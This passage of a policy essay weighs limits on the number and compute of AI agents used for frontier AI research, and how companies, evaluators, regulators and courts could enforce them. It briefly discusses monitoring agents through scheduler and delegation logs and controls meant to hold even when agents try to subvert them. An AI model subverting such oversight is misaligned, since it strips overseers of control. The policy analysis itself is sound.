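A frontier company can observe its own agents better than anyone else can. Its scheduling software records which jobs are using which chips, and its managers know what the jobs are for. The company could require each job to list a responsible person, a parent agent if there is one, a purpose and a compute budget, and refuse to run any job without those entries. Clymer and colleagues suggest compute limits on experiments and a plan for restricting or shutting down agents that behave suspiciously. They add that such controls must work even when agents try to subvert them.

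Internal rules are weak because outsiders can't tell whether a company follows them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, criticizes Anthropic's plan for this. Besides its 14-day wait, the company said it had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and Anthropic decides when its security work is good enough to proceed. The 14-day wait also exempts safety and security research, so the company decides which projects count as making models more capable.

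According to the same commentary, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law thus gives a listed company some reason to describe its safety measures accurately, but no reason to adopt them.

An independent evaluator inside the company could check more. Amodei proposes giving evaluators "employee-like access" and giving the government power to block unsafe models. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices. To check a limit on agents, an evaluator would need the job scheduler's records, the logs that link parent agents to their child agents, and a sample of the briefs. Separately kept records of chip use would help reveal agents missing from the other logs. Ibrahim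 and Li argue that a delegation system should produce a faithful record of each authorization, because nobody can prevent all misuse in advance.

Of the possible enforcers, regulators have the least direct access to the agents. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues wrote that the US and UK AI safety institutes assessed models only before public release and had no mechanism for assessing models that companies used internally. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Anthropic's framework for federal law, published in June 2026, would require a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious incidents within 15 days. A company could increase its number of agents several-fold between reports, so a regulator enforcing a cap would need more frequent figures or an evaluator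 on site.

Courts may also act after harm has occurred. Blycha and colleagues cite a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If such claims succeed, a company might run fewer agents than it can supervise to avoid paying damages.

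### Objections to a limit

A company that restricts its agents when its competitors don't may fall behind them. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

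Both companies say rules should apply to everyone, but they disagree about who should set them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts OpenAI's reliance on standards agreed among laboratories with Amodei's call for legislation. OpenAI's essay doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The essay's perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. An agreement to limit agents would have the same problems, and rivals would also have to agree on how to count agents.

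A national law would still not bind foreign competitors. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. IFP recommends tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time. It also recommends talks with China on joint guidelines and preparations for verification. Large groups of chips are hard to hide, so two governments might be able to verify a limit on computing power. A limit on how agents organize their work would be far harder to verify, since one country would need to inspect the other's software logs.

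A limit would also be hard to enforce on open-weight models, because anyone can download one, run it on their own hardware and remove whatever limits its maker built into the harness. These models also limit how long a rule could slow AI development before open-weight developers caught up with closed ones. Suppose the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones, and a rule cuts the closed developers' pace by 40 percent, which is about the largest cut that METR's figures on Anthropic suggest would follow from removing all AI help. If open-weight developers kept up their own pace, they would gain 0.4 months every month and catch up after ten months.

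That estimate probably exaggerates how fast open-weight developers would catch up. They learn from closed models, sometimes by training on their outputs, so if progress on closed models slowed, theirs would too. A law could also cover the larger open-weight developers within its jurisdiction. Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. A person with one computer might run a few unregulated agents, but running 30,000 takes a data center, which is much easier to find. Open weights are therefore a serious problem for any rule meant to reach every user, but a smaller one for a rule about very large-scale research.

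Critics can also object that a limit would burden harmless work. Most subagents read logs, convert files or check other agents' output, and slowing them does not improve safety. IFP's policy criteria include slowing the spread of existing AI as little as possible and targeting only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. A cap on every agent that starts another would meet neither criterion. A high compute threshold would meet them better, though large harmless projects would still have to apply for an exemption or go more slowly.

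Finally, officials may not be able to write such a rule well. IFP describes policymakers as "poorly equipped" to measure and forecast changes in AI research, and warns against building a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default limits on subagents several times in one summer, so a statute that set a maximum depth or number of subagents would have been out of date within weeks.

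IFP proposes preparing now by giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials. It fears that if the risks appear while the government is unprepared, political pressure will lead to a cruder response, such as a broad ban on new data centers. A legislature could also put the purpose and the reporting duties into law and let an agency revise the numbers. Anthropic's framework similarly calls for a review of its criteria at least once a year. A limit could still be badly chosen, but regular revision shortens the time it stays in force.

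### A general limit or one for frontier research

A general limit would apply to anyone whose agents start other agents. The makers of harnesses would have to enforce it, because no regulator could inspect millions of users. Most users would keep the default settings, so the limit might look effective in the statistics. But the people with the strongest reason to exceed it would write their own harness or use an open-source one, so the rule would restrict ordinary software work more than AI research.

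A limit confined to AI research inside frontier companies would cover far fewer people. A law could define those companies using the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, which would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hobbyists, hospitals and nearly all software firms would fall outside that definition. An evaluator could work inside each company it covered, and OpenAI and Anthropic already measure how much their agents do.

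The narrower limit is also hard to define, because it depends on what counts as AI research. Bun, the program that Sumner's 64 agents rewrote, has many kinds of users, but Claude Code also runs on it, so a faster Bun could make Anthropic's research agents slightly faster. A rule that covered all such work would apply to almost all engineering at Anthropic. A rule that covered only training methods and experiments on models would miss some work useful to AI research, but an evaluator could apply it by reading a sample of jobs and asking the people responsible what each was for.

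Companies might also move research outside the rule's scope by paying a small contractor to run the agents, or by labeling capability research as safety research. A law could count a contractor's work for a covered company as the company's own, and the evaluator could check how the results were used. If a method from an exempt safety project later appeared in the training of a more capable model, that would show that the exemption had allowed work that advanced capabilities, though the evaluator might not find out until months later.

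For slowing AI research, the narrower limit is the better choice despite these leaks. It applies to the labor that could compound, spares most harmless uses and needs only a few inspectors with good access. It would also work better as a ceiling on all agent labor in capability research than as a ban on spawning. An evaluator can calculate total agent-hours or tokens from the company's scheduler and chip records, whereas a ban on spawning would again require arguing over which script had created an agent. The chip records may reveal that a company has reported too low a total, but an evaluator who can't obtain them independently has to trust the company's report.
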